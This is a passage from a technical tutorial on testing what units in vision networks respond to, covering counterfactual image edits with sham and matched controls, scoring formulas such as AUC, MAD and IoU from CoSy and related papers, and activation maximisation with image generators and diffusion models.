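Reconstruction changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so redrawing doesn't explain the drops of 4.2 to 8.0 points, but wrong labels might explain a good part of them. When people checked 50 edited pictures, the original label was still plausible for 95%. If the other 5% are typical and the networks no longer give the original label for them, a network that is normally right 80% of the time would lose about 4 points from this alone. The estimate is rough because the sample was small. The comparison also isn't fully paired. It subtracts the average accuracy for all originals from the average for all edited pictures, and some photographs may have more surviving edits than others.

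ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies, but not after an edit changed the huskies to schnauzers, which suggests that it relied partly on the dogs' breed.

Changing the background shifted the networks' confidence most, but these edits also got the lowest success score, 3.3 out of 5, because they sometimes altered the wrong region. Other edits introduced stereotypes. Changing "woman" to "lifeguard" also changed the person's apparent gender and made them muscular, and changing "people" to "athletes" changed a person's apparent race. The reconstructed pictures can't show these faults, because their captions never changed.

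### Changing one attribute of a face

Researchers have used a similar approach to study how networks respond to faces. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, worked with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of generator that turns a vector z into a picture. Moving the vector changes the face:

z′ = z + αn,

where n is the direction for an attribute and α sets the amount. To find directions for race and gender, they generated 100,000 faces, labelled them with an existing classifier, and trained linear classifiers to separate the vectors. Each n is perpendicular to the boundary that a linear classifier drew.

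In one study, researchers made six versions of each of 100 starting faces, covering two genders and three racial groups, and then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of each version. They combined the resulting 10,200 images into 48,000 pairs. Nine people judged whether each pair showed the same person, and nine rated the attributes of each image, for a total of 555,000 judgements. All three face-recognition networks they tested made the fewest errors on White faces. One network was significantly worse for Black women when the pose changed. Pose and expression affected the networks more than age and lighting did.

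Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan acknowledge that their edits sometimes changed other attributes. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes one way this can happen. If a classifier relies on correlated attributes, the direction perpendicular to its boundary mixes them, so a single edit along it can change hair colour, gender and makeup together. People's ratings help catch this, but only for the attributes they rate.

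Whether an edit should also change related attributes depends on what is being tested. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) distinguishes edits that change only the target attribute from edits that also change whatever it would normally affect. If an edit that ages a face also turns the hair grey, the image may look more natural, but researchers can't tell from it whether a unit responds to wrinkles or to grey hair.

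Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, showed CLIP 18,000 faces made by the same method. They scored each face by how much closer CLIP placed it to "a photo of a friendly person", for example, than to "a photo of a person". They then recorded the absolute difference in score between paired images that differed in one attribute. Smiling changed the score more than age did, and lighting changed it about as much as age did. In ordinary photographs, a difference in score between age groups could therefore arise because one group smiles more.

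As with viewpoint and fog, the ranking depends on the range of each attribute in the pictures. The p-values are also too small, because Hausladen and colleagues drew 8,000 differences per attribute from the same 100 starting faces.

They also found small brightness differences between the six demographic groups and did not correct them. Since lighting mattered about as much as age, brightness could account for some of the differences between groups. One of their main findings was that CLIP's association of Black women with warmth fell from youth to middle age and then rose again. This pattern didn't appear in two collections of photographs. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that uncontrolled attributes obscured it there, but the pattern could also come from the way the GAN ages faces.

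### Controls for the edit itself

#### A sham edit

A sham edit puts the picture through the same process without changing its content, as the reconstructed pictures in *LANCE* did. It shows how much of the effect comes from the process. Suppose 40 photographs of people in bow ties give these average activations (the numbers are invented):

| Version | Activation |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 9 |
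| Sham edit ("change nothing") | 7 |
| Bow tie removed | 5 |

Removing the bow tie appears to lower the activation by 4. But the sham edit lowers it by 2, perhaps because the unit also responds to fine fabric texture, which the editor blurs. Half of the apparent effect therefore comes from the editing process. The effect of the bow tie is better measured between the two processed versions:

d̄ = mean(removed − sham) = 5 − 7 = −2.

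If these 40 differences have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2/√40 = 0.32, so the bow tie still has a clear effect.

A real experiment found a similar proportion. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used Qwen-Image-Edit to remove one object from each picture, and measured how much a vision-language model's answer probabilities changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same 500 examples also received a sham edit, in which Qwen-Image-Edit was instructed to preserve the content.

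| When the model answered | Sham edit | Object removed | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before explaining | 0.035 | 0.096 | 0.061 (0.042 to 0.081) |
| After reasoning in writing | 0.079 | 0.138 | 0.060 (0.028 to 0.092) |

The sham shift was 36% as large as the removal shift in the first case and 57% in the second. This measure ignores direction, so random changes can't cancel out and even a harmless edit gives a positive score. The absolute differences in the face study also ignore direction. Signed activation differences are easier to interpret because random changes tend to average out, leaving any systematic change.

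If making a sham version of every edit isn't practical, the unedited pictures can at least be run through the same editing model. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used Gemini to reproduce its unedited pictures so that they would share the look of the edited ones. A sham edit may still understate the unintended changes, since an editing model may disturb a picture less when told to change nothing than when told to remove something.

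#### An edit of equal size elsewhere

Removing an object also leaves a repainted patch, which a sham edit doesn't. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, controlled for this in medical images by erasing a lesion in one copy and repainting a patch of the same shape elsewhere in another. The score was

gap = P(denies or refers | lesion erased) − P(denies or refers | patch elsewhere),

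where "refers" means that the model passes the case to a doctor. A model that responds only to the presence of an edit should score about 0.

Nine leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored between 0.27 and 0.47 and still reported between 41% and 62% of the erased lesions. Some of these reports may have been reasonable, because two trainee physicians who didn't know which images were edited called a finding present in 54.7% of their readings of images with erased lesions. For colonoscopy images, the physicians' readings suggested that the erasures had worked, but the leading models still reported 45% of the erased polyps. An experimenter testing a unit should likewise have people confirm that the concept is gone before treating a steady activation as evidence that the unit doesn't respond to that concept.

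Gurram also showed that a network can learn to respond to the edit itself. A small model was trained on images with erased lesions, but not on matching images with the lesion intact and a patch repainted elsewhere. When a tool not used in training repainted a patch away from the lesion, the model reported 43.2% of intact lesions as absent. Including the matching images in training cut this to 16.0%.

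A distant patch is in a different place from the target, which matters if a unit is more sensitive to the centre of the picture. Gurram therefore also repainted a ring of equal area just outside the lesion. The trained model denied the intact lesion in 7.7% of images with a repainted ring and 4.2% with a repainted distant patch, a difference small enough to be chance. Putting the lesion's original pixels back into the erased image brought denials down to 7.0%. This check would also work well for a unit. If the missing bow tie caused the drop in activation, pasting it back should reverse most of the drop.

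#### A measure of unintended change

An automatic check can compare where the picture changed with where it should have changed. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) requires enough change inside the target's mask and little outside it. The chain-of-thought study used two numbers:

changed fraction = changed pixels / all pixels,

consensus = changed pixels on the object / changed pixels.

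It rejected a pair if the changed fraction was above 0.20 or the consensus was below 0.5. The second limit is lenient because it accepts a pair in which half of the changed pixels lie outside the object. Even so, only 35.5% of the candidates from one collection and 41.1% from the other passed all the filters. People then found the edit and its description correct in 87.9% of a sample of 141. Because the filters rejected most candidates, the surviving pairs may over-represent small objects on plain backgrounds, so a report should compare them with the rejected pairs.

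An editor's success rate depends heavily on the criteria for success. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) reports that Qwen-Image-3.0 succeeded in 86.6% of 5,079 edits, each meant to change one object or attribute. An experimenter choosing an editor could compare candidates on PIE-Bench, a set of 700 images with edit masks. *Consistent-Inversion* (2026) uses this set to measure how well editors preserve the rest of the picture.

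Pixel counts don't distinguish a necessary change to a shadow from an unwanted change to a face. A model used as a judge can in principle, but *PreserveReward* (2026) warns that judges focused on overall meaning may miss small changes to markings, textures or identity.

The experimenter can also plot each pair's difference in activation against the amount of unintended change. If the difference shrinks towards zero in the pairs with the least unintended change, the bow tie probably didn't cause it.

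#### Adding the concept as well as removing it

Suppose the experimenter in the invented example also adds bow ties to 40 photographs of people without them. If the unit responds to bow ties, adding one should raise its activation and removing one should lower it. If it responds to the editing process instead, both edits would change its activation in the same direction.

| Version | Bow tie in the original | No bow tie in the original |
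|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 9 | 5 |
| Sham edit | 7 | 3 |
| Bow tie removed or added | 5 | 5 |

Without the sham edit, the results look contradictory, because removing a bow tie changes the activation by R = −4 and adding one changes it by A = 0. If the concept has equal and opposite effects in the two directions and the process has the same effect in both, then

effect of the concept = (A − R) / 2 = (0 + 4) / 2 = 2,

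effect of the process = (A + R) / 2 = (0 − 4) / 2 = −2.

These match the results of the sham edits, which also give −2 for the process and leave a change of 2 for the bow tie in each direction.

With real data, the two directions may not agree as closely. An editor might add large, bright bow ties that excite the unit more than the ones in the photographs. Removing a bow tie might have little effect if the unit's output was already close to zero, or if someone else in the picture is wearing one. Looking at the pairs where the two directions disagree most is a quick way to find out which of these happened.

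## Scoring a unit's response

Edited pairs give a difference in activation for each picture. Without pairs, the experimenter has two lists of activations, one for images of the concept and one for the control set, and needs a score for how far apart they are. The experimenter has to choose both the scoring formula and the control set carefully, because a unit can score highly for reasons that have little to do with the concept.

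### How CoSy tests a description

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, set out to compare programs that describe units automatically. If such a program describes a unit as "polka dots", CoSy (short for Concept Synthesis) tests the description in three steps:

1. A diffusion model generates 50 images from a prompt that contains the description, such as "realistic photo of a close up of polka dots".
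2. The network processes these images and a control set of photographs. The controls are usually the validation set that belongs to the network's training data. For ImageNet, this is 50,000 photographs, 50 from each class. If the unit is a channel, CoSy averages its activation over positions.
3. A formula compares the activations for the generated images with those for the controls.

CoSy needs no photographs of the concept, so it can test any description that the diffusion model can draw.

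Kopf and colleagues used two formulas. Call the control activations a₁ to aₙ and the concept activations b₁ to bₘ. The first formula is

AUC = (number of pairs with aᵢ < bⱼ) / (n × m).

AUC ("area under the curve", after a graph used to assess classifiers) is the probability that a randomly chosen concept image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control does. A unit whose activation doesn't depend on the concept should score about 0.5. Hoang and colleagues also used an AUC to score near-miss concepts, with generated images of the sibling concepts as controls.

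The other formula is the mean activation difference,

MAD = (b̄ − ā) / s, with s = √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² / (n − 1)),

where ā and b̄ are the two averages and s is the standard deviation of the controls. A unit that ignores the concept should score about 0.

### Working out both scores by hand

Suppose four controls give activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and three concept images give 3.5, 5 and 6. That makes 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. The image at 3.5 beats three of the controls, and the other two images beat all four, so

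AUC = (3 + 4 + 4) / 12 = 11/12 ≈ 0.92.

For MAD, the concept images average 14.5 / 3 = 4.83 and the controls average 2.5. The controls' squared deviations are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, which add up to 5, so s = √(5/3) = 1.29 and

MAD = (4.83 − 2.5) / 1.29 ≈ 1.81.

If the highest concept activation were 60 instead of 6, AUC would still be 11/12, but MAD would rise to about 15.7. A single unusual image can therefore dominate MAD. AUC has the opposite weakness. Once every concept image activates the unit more than every control does, AUC is 1, whether the concept activations are 5, 6 and 7 or 50, 60 and 70. It makes sense to report both scores and plot the activations.

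The formula for AUC counts a tie as a loss, so a unit that outputs exactly 0 for every image would score 0 instead of 0.5. Counting each tie as half a win fixes this.

A high AUC can also overstate how well a description fits a unit. At an AUC of 0.95, a concept image activates the unit less strongly, on average, than 5% of the controls do. With the ImageNet validation set as controls, that is 2,500 photographs, as many as there are in 50 classes. The unit might respond most strongly to something the description doesn't mention.

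### Choosing the prompt and the generator

Kopf and colleagues chose their prompt by measuring how closely generated images resembled photographs. They took 50 ImageNet classes, wrote five prompts for each, and generated 50 images per prompt with two open diffusion models, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and Stable Cascade. They used CLIP to compare these images with photographs of the same class. The table shows the average cosine similarity for these classes, along with results for 50 classes from Places365, a collection of scene photographs.

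| Prompt | ImageNet, SDXL | ImageNet, Stable Cascade | Places365, SDXL | Places365, Stable Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a [concept]" | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| "a painting of [concept]" | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| "photo of [concept]" | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| "realistic photo of [concept]" | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]" | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

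They chose SDXL, with the close-up prompt for networks trained on objects and "photo of" for networks trained on scenes. The choice of prompt made little difference, except that asking for a painting was clearly worse. The close-up prompt gave the least varied images of SDXL's five prompts, with an average similarity to one another of 0.89, compared with 0.84 for "photo of". For testing a unit, the extra variety may matter more than a gain of 0.01 in resemblance to photographs.

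Changing the random seed had almost no effect on the AUC. For six output units of ResNet18, a small classifier, ten sets of images from different seeds gave an average AUC of 0.998, with a standard deviation of 0.0007. But these scores were so close to the maximum that they had little room to vary, and a unit with an AUC of 0.8 could be less stable. Changing the seed also can't reveal problems with the prompt itself.

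### True labels against random ones

A classifier's output unit has a known label, the name of its class, so researchers can use output units to test the scoring itself. Kopf and colleagues picked 50 output units from each of four ImageNet classifiers and scored each unit with images of its own class and with images of a randomly chosen class.

| Network | AUC, true label | AUC, random label | MAD, true label | MAD, random label |
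|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

Both scores separate true labels from random ones very well on average. The MAD for ViT-B/16 is about twice that for ResNet18, although their AUCs are nearly the same, so MAD is not comparable between networks.

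The random labels' AUCs also varied widely around their averages, with a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.23 within each network. If the scores follow a bell curve, roughly one random label in seven would reach 0.7, so an AUC of 0.7 for a single unit is weak evidence that its description is right.

This was an easy test, because each output unit had been trained to respond to its class, and most random classes have little in common with the true one. Distinguishing similar classes, such as "coffee mug" and "teacup", would be harder.

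### Ranking three programs that describe units

Kopf and colleagues then used CoSy to compare three programs on units just before the output layer, where nobody knows the true labels:

- MILAN describes the image regions that activate a unit, using a captioning model trained on people's descriptions of such regions.
- CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to find the word that best matches the photographs that activate the unit.
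- INVERT uses labelled photographs and picks the label with the highest AUC.

The table shows their 2024 results, averaged over 50 units in each network, with AUC first and MAD in brackets. DINO ViT-S/8 is a transformer trained on unlabelled images.

| Network (training images) | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 0.61 (0.69) | 0.93 (3.85) | 0.93 (3.23) |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 0.44 (−0.08) | 0.95 (4.98) | 0.96 (4.62) |
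| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.53 (0.12) | 0.78 (1.29) | 0.89 (1.67) |
| DINO ViT-S/8 (ImageNet) | 0.59 (0.37) | 0.95 (4.59) | 0.73 (2.70) |
| DenseNet161 (Places365) | 0.56 (0.44) | 0.82 (2.52) | 0.85 (2.21) |
| ResNet50 (Places365) | 0.65 (1.11) | 0.92 (3.73) | 0.94 (3.54) |

MILAN came last everywhere, with scores not far from those of random labels. This may be partly because it produced descriptions such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and even "nothing", which a diffusion model can't draw reliably. A low score can mean that the description is wrong or that the images don't show what it describes. The same uncertainty applies to the lower scores in the earlier layers of ResNet18, where units tend to respond to simple patterns that are hard to put into words and hard to draw.

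Which of the other two programs ranks higher depends on the score. INVERT had the higher AUC in four networks, and CLIP-Dissect had the higher MAD in five. Kopf and colleagues note that AUC may favour INVERT, which chooses its labels by AUC. Given the spread of scores between units, the difference in AUC is clear only in the two transformers, and each favours a different program. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) add in *LINE* that CoSy had put the datasets' class names into both programs' vocabularies, which raised their scores.

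### When the unit responds to the generated style

In CoSy, the concept images are generated but the controls are photographs. A unit that responds to something typical of generated images, such as smooth surfaces or glossy lighting, would score well on almost any description. The close-up prompt may also produce blurred backgrounds more often than they appear in the controls, in which case a unit that detects blur would score well too.

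The random-label scores are some evidence against the possibility that the generated style itself generally excites the output units. The images for random labels were also generated, so they would have scored above 0.5 if the style had this effect. They scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and between 0.49 and 0.52 in a repeat of the test that excluded the target class.

But this test covered only output units. Training pushes an output unit to respond to one class and ignore everything else, including style, whereas a hidden unit may well respond to a texture or a kind of light. MILAN's average of 0.44 on the hidden units of ResNet50 suggests that the generated style didn't raise activations across that layer overall, but a few of the 50 units averaged could still respond strongly to style.

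Kopf and colleagues also compared generated images with photographs of the same class, again using output units. The generated images gave slightly higher activations in all four networks, though the two sets of activations overlapped a lot. The difference might come from style or from the prompt, since a close-up shows the object more clearly than many photographs do.

#### Using generated images as controls

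The remedy is to generate the controls too, using the same diffusion model, settings and prompt template, so that only the concept differs. In this invented example, all three units respond equally to generated coffee mugs.

| Unit | Generated mugs | Other generated images | Photographs without mugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Every unit appears to prefer mugs by 4 when the generated mug images are compared with photographs. When they are compared with the other generated images, A still prefers mugs by 4 and B has no preference. C prefers them by 2, so half of its apparent preference for mugs was a response to generated images in general.

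The controls should come from many prompts, such as 50 randomly chosen concepts with a few images each, because the content of a single prompt would be another confound. It is also useful to calculate a separate AUC for the generated controls against the photographs, which repeats the random-label test for the unit being scored. A result well above 0.5 means that the unit responds more strongly to generated images than to photographs, whatever the generated images show.

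Using generated images as controls doesn't remove the effect of a style that appears with only one concept. Random controls also can't show whether a unit responds to mugs or to anything with a handle, so near-miss concepts, such as other objects with handles, are still necessary.

A program may also gain an advantage if it searches for descriptions using the same diffusion model that the test uses. Zaigrajew and colleagues' program scored slightly lower on CoSy when it searched with a different model.

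### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

Even with good controls, a description can be correct but incomplete. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with an imaginary "pets" neuron. They show it six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and it activates for the first three. They compare four descriptions using three measures:

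recall = active images that show the concept / all active images,

precision = active images that show the concept / all images that show the concept,

IoU = active images that show the concept / images that are active or show the concept.

IoU stands for "intersection over union". Some papers swap the names of recall and precision because they treat the unit as a detector of the concept, whereas Oikarinen and colleagues treat the description as a prediction of when the unit will be active.

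| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same score, and precision gives "pet", "dog" and "cat" the same score. Of the three measures, only IoU scores "pet" above all the others.

Like precision, a test that uses only images of one prompted concept can't show whether the unit also responds to other concepts. If the experimenter generates 50 images of dogs and all 50 activate the unit, cats might activate it too. AUC and MAD don't solve this problem, because CoSy uses the same controls for every description. If the unit responds equally to dogs and cats, "dog", "cat" and "pet" all get the same score. If it responds slightly more to poodles than to other pets, "poodle" gets the highest score, even though it is the least complete description.

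Generated images are better at exposing a description that is too broad. If a unit that responds to dogs is described as "animal", that prompt should produce some bears and flamingos that leave the unit inactive. But this depends on the diffusion model generating a variety of animals. Kopf and colleagues generated images of "ladybug", "pug" and every broader category above them, up to "entity", and found that the images for broader terms were no more varied than those for narrower ones. If most of the images for "animal" showed dogs, the description could still score well. Prompts that name particular animals would be a safer test.

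### Two sanity checks for a score

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the two kinds of mistake into tests that any score can undergo. They start with images labelled for a concept that describes the unit well, and then damage the labels:

- The missing labels test removes a random half of the "concept present" labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow.
- The extra labels test adds the label to randomly chosen images until twice as many have it, which imitates a description that is too broad.

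Either change should lower the score. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1, and a score passed if it dropped by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units in each of the two tests. They ran the tests on real units from vision and language models, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. The results were nearly the same when they replaced the random changes with real broader and narrower ImageNet categories.

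The table shows the percentage of real units for which each score dropped, averaged over eight sets of units. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores in total.

| Score | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8 | 99.99 | fails |
| MAD | 59.8 | 99.3 | fails |
| Recall | 98.7 | 0 | fails |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 | fails |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | passes |
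| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 | passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 99.5 | passes |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | passes |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | passes |

They call CoSy's version "inverse AUC". Their plain AUC swaps the roles of the unit and the description, and fails the extra labels test instead. Their MAD omits the division by the standard deviation. Restoring the division wouldn't help CoSy choose between "dog" and "pet", because both are scored against the same controls and so have the same standard deviation.

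#### Why AUC barely notices missing labels

The failure comes from concepts being rare. Take a unit that outputs 1 for every image with the concept and 0 for all others, and let γ be the share of images with the concept. At first, AUC is 1. Removing half of the labels moves those images into the control group, where they make up (γ/2) / (1 − γ/2) of the total. They tie with the images that are still labelled, and each tie counts as half a win, so

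drop in AUC = γ / (2 × (2 − γ)).

The drop is 0.17 for a concept that appears in half of all images, but only 0.00025 for a single ImageNet class, which makes up 0.1% of the validation set. IoU drops by 0.5 in both cases because its calculation excludes the thousands of images that neither show the concept nor activate the unit.

This insensitivity is useful in CoSy, whose control set is unlabelled and will usually include some photographs of the concept, such as the 50 photographs of coffee mugs in the ImageNet validation set. These photographs hardly affect AUC. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, but advise against relying on AUC or MAD alone.

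#### The five scores that pass

All five scores compare the unit's activations with labels for the same images:

- Correlation (Pearson's) measures how closely activations and labels rise and fall together.
- Cosine similarity is the same calculation without first subtracting the averages.
- AUPRC is the area under a graph of precision against recall. It suits graded labels, such as a model's estimate of how likely it is that a photograph shows a dog.
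- F1 combines precision and recall: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
- IoU always ranks descriptions in the same order as F1, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

Correlation seems the best default. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each score picked out the correct descriptions of units whose function is known, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84 and F1 0.81, compared with 0.76 for CoSy's AUC and 0.70 for MAD. Most of the units tested were output units, so the order might differ for hidden units. Cosine similarity also has a serious flaw, because adding 1 to every activation, which changes nothing important about a unit, cut its result on one network from 0.90 to 0.04.

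Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a score is reliable. F1 passed on average, but removing half of the labels lowered it for only 57% of the output units of a network trained on Places365.

### The extra images a generated test needs

Even with IoU or correlation in place of AUC, the test set needs images that fit one candidate description but not the other. Suppose the test set for the pets unit has 50 generated dogs and 100 generated images without pets. The descriptions "dog" and "pet" then apply to the same 50 images, so they get the same result on every score. If 50 cats are added, the unit is active for 100 images, and "dog" covers only 50 of them. "Dog" then has an IoU of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.58, while "pet" scores 1 on both.

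A generated test therefore needs images that the description doesn't cover but that might still activate the unit. For a unit described as "dog", these could include cats, rabbits and wolves. A language model can suggest related concepts, as in Hoang and colleagues' method, but a varied set of photographs is more likely to contain surprises like the spoon that activated the dog-head unit.

The labels also have to describe what each image shows, not just which prompt produced it. If a picture generated from "a person in a park" contains a dog, it should count as a dog image. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using a second model to label every image, whether generated or photographic.

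The IoU also depends on the mix of images. With 10 cats instead of 50, the IoU for "dog" rises from 0.5 to 50/60 = 0.83, although neither the unit nor the description has changed. An IoU from a purely generated set is therefore useful for comparing descriptions on that set, but it doesn't estimate how well a description fits the images the network normally receives. Photographs in their usual proportions give a better estimate of that fit.

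#### Combining generated images with photographs

Another remedy that Oikarinen and colleagues suggest is to measure precision on generated images and recall on existing ones. They took it from Huang, Geiger and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, who tested whether neurons in language models activate for all the texts that refer to a concept, and only those. For a vision network, it could work like this:

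1. Choose a cut-off for "active", such as the activation that only 1% of photographs exceed.
2. Generate images of the concept and find the share that exceed the cut-off. This is the precision.
3. Collect the photographs that exceed the cut-off, and have people or a model judge which of them show the concept. The share that do is the recall.
4. Combine the two into F1.

The results for the pets unit might look like this (the numbers are invented):

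| Description | Precision, generated images | Recall, photographs | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Pet | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Animal | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

On the generated images alone, "dog" looks slightly better than "pet". With the photographs, "pet" looks better, because 40% of the ones that activate the unit don't show a dog.

Labelling only the strongly activating photographs keeps the work manageable, but those photographs shouldn't also be the test set for correlation. When Oikarinen and colleagues calculated correlation on 25 of the strongest images and 25 random ones, it dropped for only 60% of units in the extra labels test, because the broader description wrongly covered too few of the images. Correlation needs a random sample of photographs, or weights that correct for the uneven sampling.

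The style of generated images can make them activate the unit more strongly than photographs do. Some will then exceed the cut-off whatever they show, and the precision will be too high. Generated controls can be used to measure how often this happens. For a cut-off that only 1% of photographs exceed, a precision of 0.96 for "pet" is much less convincing if 30% of generated images without pets also exceed it than if 1% do.

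## Searching for the image that excites a unit most

The tests so far start with a hypothesis, such as that a unit responds to bow ties, and measure its response to images of them. In activation maximisation, a program first finds an image that strongly excites the unit, and the researcher then forms a hypothesis from that image.

### Why searching over pixels fails

If a(x) is the unit's activation for image x, the aim is to find

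x̂ = arg max [a(x) − R(x)],

where "arg max" means the image that makes the expression largest, and R(x) is an optional penalty for images that look unnatural. The program usually starts from random noise. It calculates the gradient ∇a(x), which lists how much the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and takes many small steps in that direction:

x ← x + η∇a(x),

where η is the step size.

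Without a penalty, this search raises the activation but usually produces patterns that people can't interpret, because it can change so many values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose changing any one of them by the full range would change the activation by only 0.01. Shifting every value by 0.01 in the helpful direction, which is too little to see, then raises the activation by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 15. The search can therefore raise the activation substantially without producing a recognisable object.

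Early remedies were hand-designed rules, such as blurring the image between steps, shifting it slightly, or penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. These rules make the images easier to interpret but also partly determine what the images look like.

### Searching among the images a generator can make

Nguyen and colleagues replaced the handmade rules with a generator G, a network that turns a list of numbers y, called a code, into an image. It had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations in CaffeNet's sixth layer. Their program searches for the code that maximises

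a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖,

with λ = 0.005. The second term keeps the code small, and the program also limits each number in the code to a range typical of photographs. The gradient runs from the unit back through the tested network to the image, and then through the generator to the code. Only the code changes. An invisible pixel pattern that would excite the unit is of little use to this search unless some change in the code can produce it.

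The images looked far more natural than earlier ones, although human and animal faces came out badly. The images were best when the tested network was CaffeNet itself and worse for GoogLeNet and ResNet. Nguyen and colleagues chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated the unit. A recognisable image therefore does not show that the search found the unit's strongest response.

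A generator trained on ImageNet also limits the search to images like those in ImageNet. Text-to-image diffusion models can generate a much wider range of images, and researchers have searched with them by adjusting the numerical inputs to the diffusion process or by learning the prompt.

### Adjusting the inputs of the diffusion process

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, took the first approach with Stable Diffusion. They used a version of the denoising procedure that adds no randomness along the way, so the starting noise and the encoded text completely determine the image. The program changes three kinds of input:

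- the starting noise, z;
- the encoded prompt, with a separate copy Cₜ for each denoising step t;
- the encoded empty prompt, also with a separate copy ∅ₜ for each step, which the model uses for classifier-free guidance.

If D is the decoder and z₀ is the compressed image at the end of denoising, the program maximises

a(D(z₀(z, C₁…C_T, ∅₁…∅_T))),

where T is the number of steps. The loss, which the program minimises, is simply the activation with a minus sign.

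The search goes as follows:

1. A vision-language model lists the objects in the five training photographs that activate the unit most.
2. Stable Diffusion makes eight images of each object from the prompt "a photograph of a [object]". The prompt with the highest average activation becomes the starting point.
3. The program generates an image, takes random crops of it, adds some noise to each crop, and runs them through the tested network.
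4. The gradient runs back from the unit through the tested network, the crops, the decoder and every denoising step to the three kinds of input. The program adjusts them and returns to step 3.

The crops and noise make it harder for the search to exploit invisible patterns, because such a pattern would have to work in many slightly different versions of the image. Storing every intermediate result from 20 or more denoising steps would take too much memory, so the program recalculates them when needed.

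Augustin and colleagues applied this method to the last hidden layer of a large ResNet. For several units, the best starting prompt was "water", but ordinary images from that prompt activated some of them only weakly. The search produced images of a different kind of water for each of four "water" units, and none of the four responded strongly to the images made for the others. This comparison is useful because it tests each unit on images similar to the ones it prefers. A researcher who read only the prompts would have given all four units the same name.

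In the examples shown, the optimised images activated the units more than any training photograph did. This is not surprising, since the program adjusted thousands of numbers to raise that one activation. Some of the increase may come from details that people can't see. To check, one could describe the optimised image in words, generate new images from the description without any search, and measure their activations. High activations would support the description, but low ones would be harder to interpret because words may be too coarse to specify the right kind of water.

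The starting prompt also makes the search depend on the photographs. If the five strongest photographs all show lakes, the search starts with a lake and may never reach blue glass, even if the unit responds to it just as strongly. Augustin and colleagues aim to visualise only one concept per unit, so a researcher who wants to find others should repeat the search from several prompts.

#### Starting from a photograph

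The same program can start from a photograph and edit it to raise or lower a unit's activation, with a penalty for changing the main object. For a unit linked to the class "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand around the crab and lowering it removed the sand. The network's confidence in "fiddler crab" also changed a lot, although the crab itself hardly changed. In another test, the program changed only the surface of the water in pictures of a fireboat and an alligator, and the network labelled both "great white shark".

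Augustin and colleagues checked eight units that earlier researchers had labelled as responding to either the object or its surroundings. They mapped which parts of each edited picture contributed to the activation. For the four "surroundings" units, 77% to 86% of the map lay outside the object, compared with 31% to 50% for the four "object" units. The penalty pushes changes into the background, so all eight figures are probably too high, but this doesn't explain the gap between the groups.

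Their user study tested a related use of the program, editing a photograph until a classifier gives it a different label. Thirty volunteers each compared these edits with those from an older method on up to 30 pictures.

| Judgement | DiG-IN | Older method |
|---|---|---|
| Looks realistic | 76.0% | 40.4% |
| Shows features of the new class | 81.3% | 63.7% |
| Changes mainly the object | 89.1% | 73.8% |
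| Better overall | 59.5% | 18.1% |

The study left out pictures for which either method had failed to change the label convincingly. It also didn't include images made for hidden units, so it can't show whether seeing such an image helps people understand the unit.

### Learning the words of the prompt

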